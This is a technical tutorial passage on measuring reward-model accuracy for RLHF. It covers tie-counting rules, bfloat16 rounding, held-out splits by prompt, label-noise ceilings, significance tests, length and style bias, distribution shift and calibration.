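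A collapsed head gives every response nearly or exactly the same score. This happens if its weights shrink to zero, which leaves only the constant *b*. Reading the score from the wrong token can also produce equal scores. In a left-to-right network, the hidden state at the first token depends on that token alone, so if every conversation starts with the same marker, every score is equal. If the code reads a token inside the prompt, scores differ between prompts, but the two responses to each prompt still tie.

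Rounding can produce ties even when the data and the head are fine. Most language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that saves memory but keeps only two or three significant digits. It has 128 evenly spaced values between each power of two and the next, so the gap between neighboring values doubles at each power of two.

| Size of the score | Spacing in bfloat16 | Spacing in float16 | Spacing in float32 |
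|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.0078 | 0.00098 | 0.00000012 |
| 8 to 16 | 0.0625 | 0.0078 | 0.00000095 |
| 32 to 64 | 0.25 | 0.031 | 0.0000038 |

Scores of 10.01 and 10.03 both round to 10 in bfloat16. Scores of 0.01 and 0.03 have the same difference but stay distinct because bfloat16 values are much closer together near zero. Adding a constant to every score can therefore change strict accuracy, even though it leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged.

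The size of this effect depends on how many pairs are close. Suppose the score differences before rounding follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, so that the chosen response scores higher in 69.1% of pairs. Near zero, the share of pairs that become ties is roughly the spacing times the height of this distribution at zero, which is 0.176. That gives:

| Where the close pairs score | Tied scores | Strict accuracy | Half-credit accuracy |
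|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 0.3% | 69.0% | 69.1% |
| 8 to 16 | 1.1% | 68.6% | 69.1% |
| 32 to 64 | 4.4% | 66.9% | 69.1% |

Strict accuracy falls by more than two points from the first row to the last, although the score differences before rounding are the same. Half-credit accuracy barely changes, because rounding turns about as many narrow losses as narrow wins into ties.

Scores this far from zero do occur. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the best model's scores for chosen and rejected responses had a midpoint of about −15, where bfloat16 values are 0.0625 apart.

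Developers can run into this without choosing bfloat16. According to Hugging Face's August 2026 documentation, TRL loads a model's weights in 32-bit precision by default but turns on bfloat16 mixed precision. In this mode, PyTorch keeps the weights in 32 bits but runs most matrix multiplications in bfloat16, normally including the one in the scalar head. The score is then rounded to bfloat16, and storing it later as a 32-bit number doesn't restore the lost digits.

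The simplest fix is to convert the last hidden state and the head's weights to 32 bits before multiplying them, with mixed precision switched off for that step. Subtracting the average score afterwards doesn't help, because the rounding has already happened. A centring penalty during training helps because it keeps the scores closer to zero, where floating-point numbers are more finely spaced.

A 32-bit head removes most of the ties, but it doesn't make tiny score differences reliable. The network that produces the hidden states still rounds at every layer, and changing the batch size can slightly change the rounding errors. The developer can score the held-out pairs twice with different batch sizes and count how many pairs change order. If 30 of 1,000 pairs do, the model's ordering of those 30 is very weak evidence of which response is better.

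### The rules that libraries and papers use

LlamaFactory (2025), an open-source toolkit for fine-tuning language models, uses strict accuracy. Its code checks whether each chosen score is greater than the rejected one and averages the results over all pairs. A tie therefore counts as zero, and a small final batch gets no extra weight.

TRL's current documentation also describes strict accuracy, averaged over each logging interval. The Hugging Face page from April 2025 did not define accuracy, so anyone reading an older TRL result has to check the code to see how it was computed.

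A 2025 version of the `compute_accuracy` function in Hugging Face's TRL library removes pairs with equal scores from both the count of correct pairs and the total, and prints a warning with the number removed. For three pairs, one correct, one incorrect and one tied, it returns 50%, while strict accuracy is 33.3%. In the example with 1,000 pairs, it would report 72.9%, while the current definition gives 70.0%. A developer who upgrades the library could mistake the lower figure for a worse model.

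If every pair ties, the function has nothing left to average and returns NaN ("not a number"), the value software uses for undefined results. The scores themselves can also become NaN if training breaks down numerically. NaN does not equal itself, so the check for ties misses these pairs. `argmax` then returns the position of the first NaN, which belongs to the chosen response, and the function counts the pair as correct. A model that gives every response a score of NaN would therefore get 100% accuracy. The code at the start of this section prevents this by stopping if any score is not finite.

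An older version of the trainer from Hugging Face (2023) can also create ties because it compares the scores after passing them through a softmax, which turns them into two probabilities that add up to one. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding can hide only score differences smaller than about one ten-millionth. In bfloat16, both probabilities round to 0.5 whenever the scores differ by less than about 0.004, so scores of 0.001 and 0.002 become a tie.

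The same line of code averages a model's outputs before comparing them, so a model accidentally trained with two outputs instead of one would still get a normal-looking accuracy. This is probably part of why the mistake went unnoticed.

Half credit appears in Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They define accuracy as

$$\text{half-credit accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\mathbb{1}[\Delta_i > 0] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[\Delta_i = 0]\right)$$

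where Δ is again the chosen score minus the rejected one. Their study compares ordinary reward models with implicit ones, which have no scalar head and score responses as DPO does. Since all these scores are zero before training, half-credit accuracy starts at 50%, which is what guessing would give, while strict accuracy starts at 0% and jumps after the first update.

In one comparison across several test sets, Razin and colleagues treat two models as equal if their accuracies are within one percentage point. The two-point difference between strict and half-credit accuracy in the example above would be enough to rank one model above another, so a comparison like this needs to count equal scores the same way for every model.

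RewardBench uses the strict rule and counts a win only if the chosen response scores higher. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses sets of four responses instead of pairs in five of its six parts. The model has to give the one correct response the highest score, so guessing gets 25% instead of 50%. Accuracy on these sets isn't comparable with pairwise accuracy. If the correct response beats two of the three wrong ones, a pairwise measure counts two wins out of three, while the best-of-four measure counts the whole set as an error.

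The natural way to extend half credit to four responses is to divide one point equally among those that share the highest score. A model that scores all four equally then gets 25%. The rule matters more for generative judges that give whole-number ratings, since a judge rating from 1 to 10 will often give several responses the same rating.

### Choosing between strict and half credit

Strict accuracy is a good default for finding faults. A collapsed model scores 0%, an obvious sign of a fault, whereas its half-credit accuracy of 50% might be mistaken for that of a model that hasn't learned anything yet. Strict accuracy is also never higher than half-credit accuracy, so a paper that reports it can't be using ties to improve its result.

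However, adding tiny random numbers to the scores can improve strict accuracy without improving the model. In the example, this would break the 40 ties, turn about 20 of them into wins, and raise strict accuracy from 70% to about 72%. Half-credit accuracy is already 72%, because it equals the model's average accuracy if a coin flip decided each tie.

This also makes half credit the better estimate of how well a model picks from two responses. In the example, best-of-N sampling with N = 2 selects the response people preferred in 72% of pairs if it chooses at random between responses with equal scores.

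Half credit is fairer when models run at different numeric precisions. Suppose a second model has no ties and an accuracy of 71%. It beats the first model by one percentage point under strict counting but loses by one under half credit. If rounding caused the first model's ties, the half-credit result is probably closer to what we would measure with a 32-bit head.

Half credit fits two older statistics as well. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree by subtracting the share of pairs in the wrong order from the share in the right order. In its simplest version, tau-a, ties stay in the total, which gives

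$$\tau = \frac{W-L}{n}, \qquad \text{half-credit accuracy} = \frac{1+\tau}{2}$$

In the example, τ is (700 − 260)/1,000, or 0.44, and half-credit accuracy is (1 + 0.44)/2, or 72%. A τ of 0 corresponds to 50%. Reversing every label changes only the sign of τ, so half-credit accuracy would fall from 72% to 28%. Strict accuracy would fall from 70% to 26%, which don't add up to 100% because ties count as errors both times.

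The area under the ROC curve, a common measure for classifiers, equals the probability that a randomly selected positive example scores higher than a randomly selected negative one, counting each tie as half. Half-credit accuracy uses the same calculation but compares each chosen response only with the rejected response in its pair.

That restriction is important because a pairwise reward model's training leaves score differences between prompts undetermined. The explanations of the blue sky score 1.2 and 0.2, and the tax answers score 5.2 and 4.2, with the chosen response higher each time, so pairwise accuracy is 100%. The ordinary area under the curve is 75%, because it also compares the chosen explanation (1.2) with the rejected tax answer (4.2) and counts an error. Software that computes this area from one long list of chosen and rejected scores therefore penalises the model for differences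 between prompts.

### Held-out pairs with tied labels

A tied score means the reward model gave two responses the same score, whereas a tied label means an annotator called them equally good. Ordinary accuracy can't score a pair with a tied label because neither response was chosen. If the response listed first were arbitrarily treated as the winner, the strict rule would count the pair as correct whenever the model scored that response higher, even though the annotator had no preference.

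Pairs with tied labels lower the measured accuracy of good models. In UltraFeedback, 12.1% of the chosen-rejected pairs had equal ratings. If the winners of those pairs were picked at random, a model that ordered all the other pairs correctly would be expected to score about 94%. If the builders' choices were biased, for example towards length, these pairs would favour models with the same bias. Developers should therefore remove pairs with tied labels from the main held-out set and test them separately.

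A tied label can still test the model, because the two scores should be close. Requiring exactly equal scores would be too strict, since a 32-bit model almost never gives two different responses the same score. With a threshold ε, the model predicts a tie if the scores differ by at most ε, and otherwise predicts that the higher-scoring response wins.

Deutsch, Foster and Freitag proposed this in *Ties Matter* (2023) for automatic measures of translation quality, which face the same problem when human ratings tie. Their accuracy counts clear preferences in the right order and correctly predicted ties, then divides by all pairs:

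$$\text{accuracy with ties} = \frac{\text{clear preferences predicted correctly} + \text{ties predicted correctly}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

They choose ε to make this figure as high as possible, a step they call tie calibration. It lets them compare measures that often give equal scores with measures that almost never do. Suppose a held-out set has 800 clear preferences and 200 tied labels. Raising the threshold could produce results like these:

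| Threshold ε | Clear preferences right | Tied labels right | Accuracy with ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 0 | 60.0% |
| 0.2 | 560 | 70 | 63.0% |
| 0.5 | 490 | 130 | 62.0% |
| 1.0 | 380 | 170 | 55.0% |

Each increase in the threshold gets more tied labels right but turns some correct predictions about clear preferences into wrongly predicted ties. The best threshold in the table is 0.2. Every model needs its own threshold, because doubling all of a model's scores also doubles the best threshold. The developer should choose it on pairs that aren't used to measure accuracy, or the measured accuracy will be slightly too high.

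The method is less useful when ties are uncommon. Under the Rao-Kupper model, if annotators label equally good responses as ties less than a third of the time, predicting a winner is always a better guess than predicting a tie, so the best threshold is zero. The accuracy then counts nearly every tied label as an error, so it can't show whether the model gives tied responses similar scores. Comparing the typical absolute score difference on tied labels with that on clear preferences is more informative.

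In RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues avoid a threshold in the Ties part, which has 102 prompts, each with several equally valid answers. For example, a request to name a colour of the rainbow has seven correct answers. The score combines two tests. Every correct answer must score higher than every incorrect one, and the gap between the correct and incorrect answers must be larger than the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring correct answers.

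Two imaginary reward models show how the second test works. Red, green and violet are correct, and brown and black are not:

| Answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Green | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| Violet | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| Brown | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Black | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Both models score the correct answer above the incorrect one in all six pairs, so each has an ordinary accuracy of 100%. Model A's lowest correct score is 1.3 points above its highest incorrect score, and its correct answers differ by only 0.2, so it passes both tests. Model B's lowest correct score is only 0.3 above its highest incorrect score, and its correct answers differ by 1.2, so it fails the second test. A policy trained with Model B would gain more from switching from violet to red than from brown to violet, so it could learn to answer "red" almost every time. The second test is meant to discourage this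 loss of variety.

Both tests compare gaps between scores from the same model, so adding a constant to all the scores or doubling them doesn't change the result. The first test is hard to pass because the model must get every comparison right, and seven correct and five incorrect answers make 35 comparisons. If the model got each one right 98% of the time and its errors were independent, it would pass only 49% of the time.

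The results at the benchmark's release suggest that treating equal answers equally is partly a separate skill. The scalar model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest overall score, 84.1, but scored 81.2 on Ties. LMUnit-llama3.1-70b, a generative judge, scored lower overall, at 80.5, but had the highest Ties score among the leading models, 90.6. Larger models may do better on Ties, since the researchers' own reward models based on Llama 3.1 scored 76.4 with 8 billion parameters and 88.3 with 70 billion. Ties has only 102 prompts, so smaller differences than these may be due to chance.

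### What to report

A developer who publishes a held-out accuracy should give the strict accuracy, the number of tied scores, the half-credit accuracy, and the numeric precision of both the network and the head. For the example, the developer could write: "Strict accuracy was 70.0% and half-credit accuracy was 72.0% on 1,000 held-out pairs with clear labels, 40 of which had tied scores. The network and head both used bfloat16." A reader can use the number of pairs and ties to work out the accuracy under the other two rules and compare the result with almost any published figure. If the held-out data also included tied labels, the developer should report their number and how they were scored on a separate line.

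Forty ties in 1,000 pairs would also be worth investigating before publication. The developer should first check for identical token sequences, then look at the tied scores. If all the tied pairs share one score, the head has probably collapsed or the code is reading the wrong token. If the scores are far from zero and the responses differ, rounding is the likely cause, and scoring the pairs again with a 32-bit head should remove most of the ties.

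## How the held-out set limits what the figure means

Two developers who count ties in the same way can still get very different accuracies from equally good reward models, because accuracy also depends on which pairs they held out, how many there are and how noisy the labels are.

### Splitting by prompt

The developer should split the dataset by prompt, so that all pairs with the same prompt end up on the same side. Shuffling the pairs and holding out a tenth of them can put pairs from one prompt on both sides. Suppose an annotator ranks four responses A, B, C, D from best to worst, which gives six pairs. If A–C is held out while A–B and B–C stay in training, the training labels already imply that A beats C. A model that has only memorised a high score for A and a low one for C will get the held-out pair right.

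Longer rankings cause more leakage between the training and held-out sets when pairs are split at random. In a ranking of nine responses, each response in a held-out pair also appears in seven other pairs, so both responses are almost always in the training set too.

Information can also leak when a held-out pair has new responses but shares its prompt with a training pair. If the model learns from a training pair that the answer to a mathematics question is 17, it can use that answer to rank two new responses to the same question. The same problem arises when annotators judge a conversation after every turn, because each prompt contains the earlier ones, so those datasets need to be split by conversation.

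A hash of the prompt makes a simple and repeatable split:

```python
def is_held_out(prompt, share=0.1):
    text = " ".join(prompt.lower().split())
    number = int(hashlib.sha256(text.encode()).hexdigest(), 16)
    return number % 10_000 < share * 10_000
```

The same prompt always gets the same assignment, even after the developer adds new data. The function ignores differences in capitals and spacing, but it treats slightly reworded prompts as different. A search for long shared phrases, like the one that found 42 HelpSteer2 prompts overlapping with RewardBench, can catch some of those.

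The split has to come before any step that discards the prompt column. One conversion example in Hugging Face's TRL documentation keeps only the chosen and rejected conversations, so a developer who splits afterwards has to recover the prompt from the first message.

### Long pairs that disappear

If TRL's filter for long pairs also runs on the held-out data, the accuracy covers only the shorter pairs. Suppose a model gets 75% of 800 short pairs and 55% of 200 long pairs right. Its accuracy is 71% on all 1,000 pairs, but 75% if the filter removes the long ones.

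The filter can also make comparisons between models unfair. Two models with different tokenisers split the same text into different numbers of tokens, so the filter may remove different pairs for each. Setting `max_length` to `None` turns the filter off. If some pairs are too long for one of the models, both accuracies should cover only the pairs short enough for both.

### The ceiling set by noisy labels

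Even a perfect reward model can't match labels that are partly random. Suppose the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, and let *d* be the true difference in utility between responses A and B. An annotator then prefers A with probability σ(*d*), as in the derivation by Sun and colleagues. A reward model that ranks A higher is right with probability σ(*d*), and one that ranks B higher is right with probability 1 − σ(*d*), which equals σ(−*d*). The best it can do is to rank the truly better response higher, which is right with probability σ(|*d*|). Averaged over *n* pairs, the best possible expected accuracy is

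$$\text{ceiling} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma(|d_i|)$$

If half the pairs have a true reward difference of 0.5 and half have a difference of 2, the highest expected accuracy is the average of 62.2% and 88.1%, or 75.2%. A model could score higher on a small held-out set by luck.

Noise also shrinks the differences in accuracy between models. In this example, the close pairs make up half the dataset. A model that orders all the wide pairs correctly and picks at random on the close ones scores 69.0%, only 6.1 points below a perfect model.

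*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports a simulation in which 33.6% of 300,000 labels drawn from a Bradley-Terry model differed from the noiseless labels. Even a model with the true ranking would therefore match only 66.4% of those labels.

The share of ambiguous pairs is a poor guide to the highest accuracy a model can reach. *ABC-Align* (2026) says its simulated noise makes about 30% of pairs ambiguous and calls this realistic. But the noise is small compared with typical differences in reward, and the stated settings imply that it flips fewer than 3% of labels. A perfect model would therefore still score above 97%.

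### What annotator agreement implies

Nobody knows the true reward differences between real responses, so researchers often compare a reward model's accuracy with how often two annotators agree. The two figures are related, but accuracy can exceed agreement. If 80% of annotators prefer response A to response B, two random annotators make the same choice 68% of the time (0.8² for both picking A plus 0.2² for both picking B). A model that always picks A matches a random annotator's label 80% of the time.

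For a mixture of pairs, agreement gives a range. If *a* is the average agreement between two independent annotators from the same pool, then

$$a \;\leq\; \text{ceiling} \;\leq\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

The ceiling equals *a* if every pair is either unanimous or evenly split, and it reaches the upper limit if the majority is the same size on every pair. In the example with differences of 0.5 and 2, agreement is 66.0%, so the ceiling must be between 66.0% and 78.3%. Its true value is 75.2%.

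In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues reported that the annotators who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. That puts the ceiling on accuracy against a single annotator's label between 72.6% and 83.6%. Their reward models were 72.4% accurate at predicting the preferences of annotators who had contributed to the training data, and 69.6% accurate for other annotators. So part of what a reward model learns is probably specific to the people who labelled its data. A developer who expects people other than those annotators to use the policy should hold out some annotators as well as some prompts.

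Agreement was lower for Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, where Bai and colleagues reported in 2022 that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on about 63% of comparisons. The helpfulness model that Siththaranjan and colleagues later trained on the dataset matched 72.6% of the helpfulness labels. A model can legitimately score above human agreement, because it can learn the majority's preference while each annotator also makes individual errors. The researchers may also have applied different standards from the crowdworkers, so we can't use the formula to convert this 63% into a ceiling on accuracy.

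Accuracy depends heavily on how many close pairs the test set contains. Meta's 2023 report on Llama 2 split the results of its helpfulness reward model by how strongly the annotators preferred the chosen response:

| Annotator's judgement | Accuracy on Meta's helpfulness pairs |
|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% |
| Better | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% |
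| All pairs | 63.2% |

The same model's accuracy could therefore be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, depending on the mix of pairs. A developer who removes close pairs to get cleaner labels also makes the test easier.

Recent accuracies differ by a similar amount between test sets. Razin and colleagues (2025) reported an average of 75.2% for ordinary reward models on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, whose labels come from GPT-4. The best model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) scored 90.9% on RewardBench, whose builders selected pairs with a clear winner. The difference of almost 16 points is weak evidence of which model is better, because the test sets differ.

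Label noise also persists. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes annotation errors as inevitable and cites evidence that even experienced moderators disagree substantially about the same content. Researchers can measure such disagreement in datasets with several judgements per pair. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four of these datasets (MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM), each with about 8,000 to 40,000 comparisons.

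Extra judgements also raise the ceiling if the majority decides the label. With three independent annotators per pair, the ceiling in the earlier example rises from 75.2% to 82.0%. If the budget is limited, extra labels are often more useful in the held-out set than in the much larger training set.

### Sampling error

A held-out set is a sample, so its accuracy would change if the developer drew another one. For an accuracy *p* on *n* independent pairs, the standard error is

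$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For an accuracy of 72% on 1,000 held-out pairs, the standard error is 1.42 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 2.8 points, either way, from 69.2% to 74.8%.

| Independent pairs | 95% margin at 72% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 200 | ±6.2 points |
| 1,000 | ±2.8 points |
| 3,000 | ±1.6 points |
| 10,000 | ±0.9 points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many pairs. The confidence interval accounts only for random variation in which pairs were sampled, not for leakage, systematic errors in the labels, or differences between the held-out prompts and those the policy will be given.

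### Comparing two models on the same pairs

The margin for one model is a poor guide to whether another model is better, because both usually find the same pairs easy or hard. What matters is the pairs on which only one of them is right. Suppose two models share a held-out set of 1,000 pairs, model A alone is right on 60 and model B alone on 40. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, gives

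$$z = \frac{60-40}{\sqrt{60+40}} = 2.0$$

If the models were equally accurate, each would win about half of the 100 disagreements, and *z* would fall beyond 1.96 in either direction about 5% of the time. The result is therefore just significant at the usual 5% threshold. An exact binomial test gives a probability of 5.7%, just above that threshold. A is probably better, but the evidence is modest.

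Treating the two accuracies as independent would discard most of this information. If the models scored 73% and 71%, the unpaired *z* is only 1.0. The 95% interval for the difference is about 0 to 4 points with pairing and −2 to 6 points without it. If the models still disagree on 10% of pairs, a one-point lead needs about 3,800 pairs to reach significance.

Testing many models on one held-out set creates a further bias. If twelve equally accurate checkpoints disagree with each other as often as these two models do, the highest-scoring one will score roughly one point above its true accuracy by luck. The developer should choose the checkpoint on a validation set and measure its accuracy on a test set that was not used to choose it.

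### When pairs share prompts

The formulas so far assume independent pairs, but pairs from one ranking aren't independent. A model that misinterprets the prompt may get many of them wrong together, and a badly wrong score for one response affects every pair it appears in.

Suppose a held-out set has 28 prompts with nine ranked responses each, which gives 1,008 pairs. If the correlation between the results of two pairs from the same prompt is 0.1, the variance of the measured accuracy grows by a factor of 1 + 35 × 0.1, or 4.5. The set is then as precise as 224 independent pairs, and the margin of error at 72% accuracy is 5.9 points instead of 2.8.

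The bootstrap handles this without an estimate of the correlation. The code draws prompts at random with replacement until it has as many as the original set, keeps every pair belonging to each drawn prompt, and computes the accuracy. It repeats this thousands of times and uses the middle 95% of the results as the interval. To compare two models, it computes the difference between them in each draw:

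```python
rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
groups = [np.flatnonzero(prompt_id == p) for p in np.unique(prompt_id)]
diffs = []
for _ in range(10_000):
    drawn = rng.integers(len(groups), size=len(groups))
    rows = np.concatenate([groups[g] for g in drawn])
    diffs.append((credit_a[rows] - credit_b[rows]).mean())
low, high = np.percentile(diffs, [2.5, 97.5])
```

Here `credit_a` and `credit_b` are arrays of numbers, with 1.0 for a correct pair and 0.0 for an incorrect one. Using 0.5 for a tied score gives the interval for half-credit accuracy. With only 28 prompts, the interval is rough, and collecting more prompts helps more than adding responses to the existing ones.

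### Length and style as shortcuts

A reward model can score well on held-out pairs for reasons unrelated to quality. Length is the easiest to check. The developer counts how often the chosen response is longer than the rejected one, with half credit for equal lengths. This gives the accuracy of picking the longer response without considering its content.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal et al. (2023) made this comparison on three datasets. They trained Llama-7B reward models once on the ordinary data and once with pairs removed so that longer and shorter responses won equally often.

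| Dataset and source of labels | Always choose the longer | Reward model | Reward model, balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, human judgements | 55.7% | 61.5% | 52.6% |
| Stack Exchange, upvotes | 59.6% | 70% | 61.9% |
| RLCD, synthetic labels | 63.1% | 80% | 73.1% |

On WebGPT, the trained model was less than six points more accurate than the length rule. Its scores correlated with length at an average of 0.72 among eight responses to the same prompt. Balancing the data reduced that correlation to −0.13, but accuracy fell almost to chance, so this model had learned little apart from length. On the synthetic dataset, the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62, which shows that balanced training data doesn't guarantee an unbiased model. Balancing also left fewer training pairs, which may explain part of the lower accuracy.

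The researchers had more success with another remedy, adding pairs in which a rejected answer to the right question was labelled better than a chosen answer to a different question. The correlation with length fell to between 0.35 and 0.43 on the three datasets, and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. High accuracy therefore doesn't require such a strong preference for longer answers.

Overall accuracy can't show how much a model relies on length, because longer responses often are better. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports accuracy separately for pairs in which the chosen response is longer and pairs in which the rejected one is. Two imaginary models show why this helps. The chosen response is longer in 60% of the held-out pairs:

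| Model | Chosen is longer | Rejected is longer | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85.0% | 50.0% | 71.0% |
| B | 72.0% | 69.5% | 71.0% |

A rule that always picks the longer response would score 100% on the first group and 0% on the second. Model A is much closer to that rule than Model B, although their overall accuracies are equal.

The labels may also be biased toward longer responses. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests that annotators may unconsciously associate longer responses with better or more complete answers. If the same annotators label the training and held-out pairs, a model that copies this habit gets a higher held-out accuracy. Splitting the results by length would not show whether the annotators preferred a longer response out of habit or for good reason.

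A test with known correct answers can reveal a length bias in a reward model. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and creates a concise correct answer, a verbose correct answer and an incorrect answer to each problem. A model without a length bias should prefer the concise and verbose correct answers to the incorrect one equally often. An older reward model based on DeBERTa did better when the correct answer was verbose, while some state-of-the-art models did worse, apparently because their training had overcorrected for length. Developers should therefore check for bias in both directions.

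Style can mislead a model in the same way. RM-Bench, a 2024 benchmark, pairs correct responses with subtly incorrect ones and includes each in several styles, from short plain text to long answers with headings and lists. When the incorrect response had the more elaborate style, leading reward models of the time averaged 46.6% accuracy, slightly worse than guessing. Those models are now old, but a developer can easily run a similar test by reformatting the rejected responses in held-out pairs, without changing their content, and counting how many pairs the model then ranks differently.

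### Accuracy on inputs unlike the training data

A random split by prompt produces held-out pairs that resemble the training pairs. In use, the reward model scores different prompts and responses, including responses from a policy trained on its scores. Razin and colleagues measured how much such shifts affect explicit reward models, which have a scalar head, and implicit ones, which score responses as DPO does.

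The researchers trained both kinds from the same six language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on the same pairs and with the same loss. They trained one set of models on UltraFeedback, which covers general chat, and another on RewardMATH, a mathematics dataset. They then tested the models on pairs similar to the training pairs, on pairs with similar content but different wording, and on pairs from other subjects. For the UltraFeedback models' second test, they used GPT-4.1 to paraphrase the held-out responses or translate them into French or Spanish.

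| Training data | Held-out pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Similar to training | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Different wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Similar to training | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Different wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Accuracy on the ordinary held-out set would have been misleading in both experiments. On UltraFeedback, the explicit models scored more than ten points higher on the held-out set, but the implicit models were about ten points better on mathematics and code. On RewardMATH, both kinds had a held-out accuracy of 97% in mathematics, but one handled new wording almost perfectly and the other was close to chance. On chat and code, neither kind was more than two points above chance.

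The explicit models' accuracy on UltraFeedback fell by 8.7 points when only the wording or language changed. Some of that drop may come from labels that no longer fit, since a paraphrase can correct a clumsy sentence or remove a detail that decided the original judgement. But the drop is three times the sampling margin for 1,000 pairs, and no confidence interval from the original test set would have included the lower accuracy.

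Razin and colleagues attribute the difference between explicit and implicit reward models to what a training step changes. In an explicit model with a frozen network, a step raises the score of a new response if its hidden state resembles that of the chosen response more than that of the rejected one. Hidden states tend to reflect meaning, so the score of a paraphrase of the chosen response usually rises too. In an implicit model, the change also depends on which exact tokens the responses share, so making one wording more likely can make a paraphrase less likely.

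A small experiment showed this. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The chosen responses expressed agreement, and the rejected responses expressed disagreement. Explicit and implicit reward models both ranked all the original pairs correctly. On paraphrased responses, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models got only about 2% right, far below chance.

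An implicit model can learn to judge responses without learning to write good ones. Razin and colleagues tested this with a puzzle in which a correct answer is a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. An implicit model ordered 99.3% of the held-out pairs correctly but couldn't produce a single correct route. This is evidence against another explanation for why implicit models do worse, which is that they also have to learn to write good responses, often a harder task than recognising them.

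A developer can't test every distribution shift, but a few hundred labelled pairs from the intended use are usually more useful than thousands of extra pairs from the training source. The developer should report accuracy separately for each source, because an average can hide a failure on one of them.

### Checking the predicted probabilities

A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often annotators choose each response. Among pairs where it gives the higher-scoring response a 70% chance of being preferred, annotators should choose that response about 70% of the time.

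The three models in this example each get 75% of the pairs right, but their held-out losses differ. Model C has a reward gap of 2.2 on half of the pairs and is right on 90% of those. On the other half, its gap is 0.4 and it is right 60% of the time.

| Model | Gap between the two scores | Accuracy | Held-out loss | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.1 on every pair | 75% | 0.562 | 0 | 0.188 |
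| B | 4 on every pair | 75% | 1.018 | 23 points | 0.241 |
| C | 2.2 or 0.4 | 75% | 0.499 | 0 | 0.165 |

Model B predicts a 98% preference for every pair. It orders three-quarters of the pairs correctly, but its loss is higher than the 0.693 that a model would get by giving every response the same score.

To check calibration, the developer computes σ(|Δ|) for every held-out pair, which is the predicted probability that people prefer the higher-scoring response. The code sorts the pairs into bins by this probability and compares the average prediction in each bin with the share of pairs in the right order. For 1,000 pairs in five bins of 200, the result might be:

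| Average prediction | Observed share | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 54% | 1 point |
| 65% | 61% | 4 points |
| 75% | 67% | 8 points |
| 85% | 74% | 11 points |
| 95% | 84% | 11 points |

This model is overconfident, especially when it predicts a strong preference. Its average prediction is 75%, but its accuracy is 68%. The expected calibration error is the average difference weighted by the number of pairs in each bin, which is 7 points here. With 200 pairs per bin, the observed shares are uncertain by about 5 to 7 points, so the difference in the second row could be due to chance, but those in the last three rows probably aren't.

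The calculation fails if the code always puts the chosen response first and uses σ(Δ). The first response then wins every time, so the observed share is 100% in every bin. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, avoids this by entering each pair twice, once in each order and with opposite labels. Using σ(|Δ|) also avoids the problem and needs only one entry per pair.

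Model A predicts 75% for every pair, so its calibration error is zero, but its predictions don't distinguish easy pairs from hard ones. According to *Know What You Don't Know* (2025), calibration error can favor such constant predictions. Model C has a lower held-out loss than Model A and a lower Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Developers should report either the held-out loss or the Brier score alongside the calibration error.

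Poor calibration is often easy to repair. *WildReward* (2026) uses Platt scaling, which multiplies the score difference by a constant, adds another constant, and passes the result through the sigmoid. The researchers fitted the constants on half of a test set and found an average calibration error below 3 points on the other half. If the score difference is the first response's score minus the second's, the added constant should be zero, because swapping the responses must turn a 70% prediction into a 30% one. Model B needs only a multiplier of 0.275, which reduces its gap of 4 to 1.1 and makes its loss equal to Model A's.

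Calibration measured on one dataset may not hold on another. *RewardUQ* selects settings with a calibration error below 5 points on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, but reports only that errors stayed below 10 on RewardBench. The smaller models mostly predicted probabilities near 50% and were slightly overconfident when their predictions were further from it. A developer who uses the probabilities, for example to send uncertain pairs to human annotators, should fit the multiplier on labelled pairs from the kind of prompts the model will be used on.

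## How well held-out accuracy has predicted the trained policy

Developers usually want a reward model for the policy they can get from it. To test whether held-out accuracy predicts policy quality, researchers train several reward models, obtain a policy from each, and check whether the more accurate models give better policies. They often summarise the result as a Pearson correlation, which is 1 if policy quality rises with accuracy in a perfect straight line, −1 if it falls in a perfect straight line, and 0 if there is no linear relationship.

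### Best-of-N sampling

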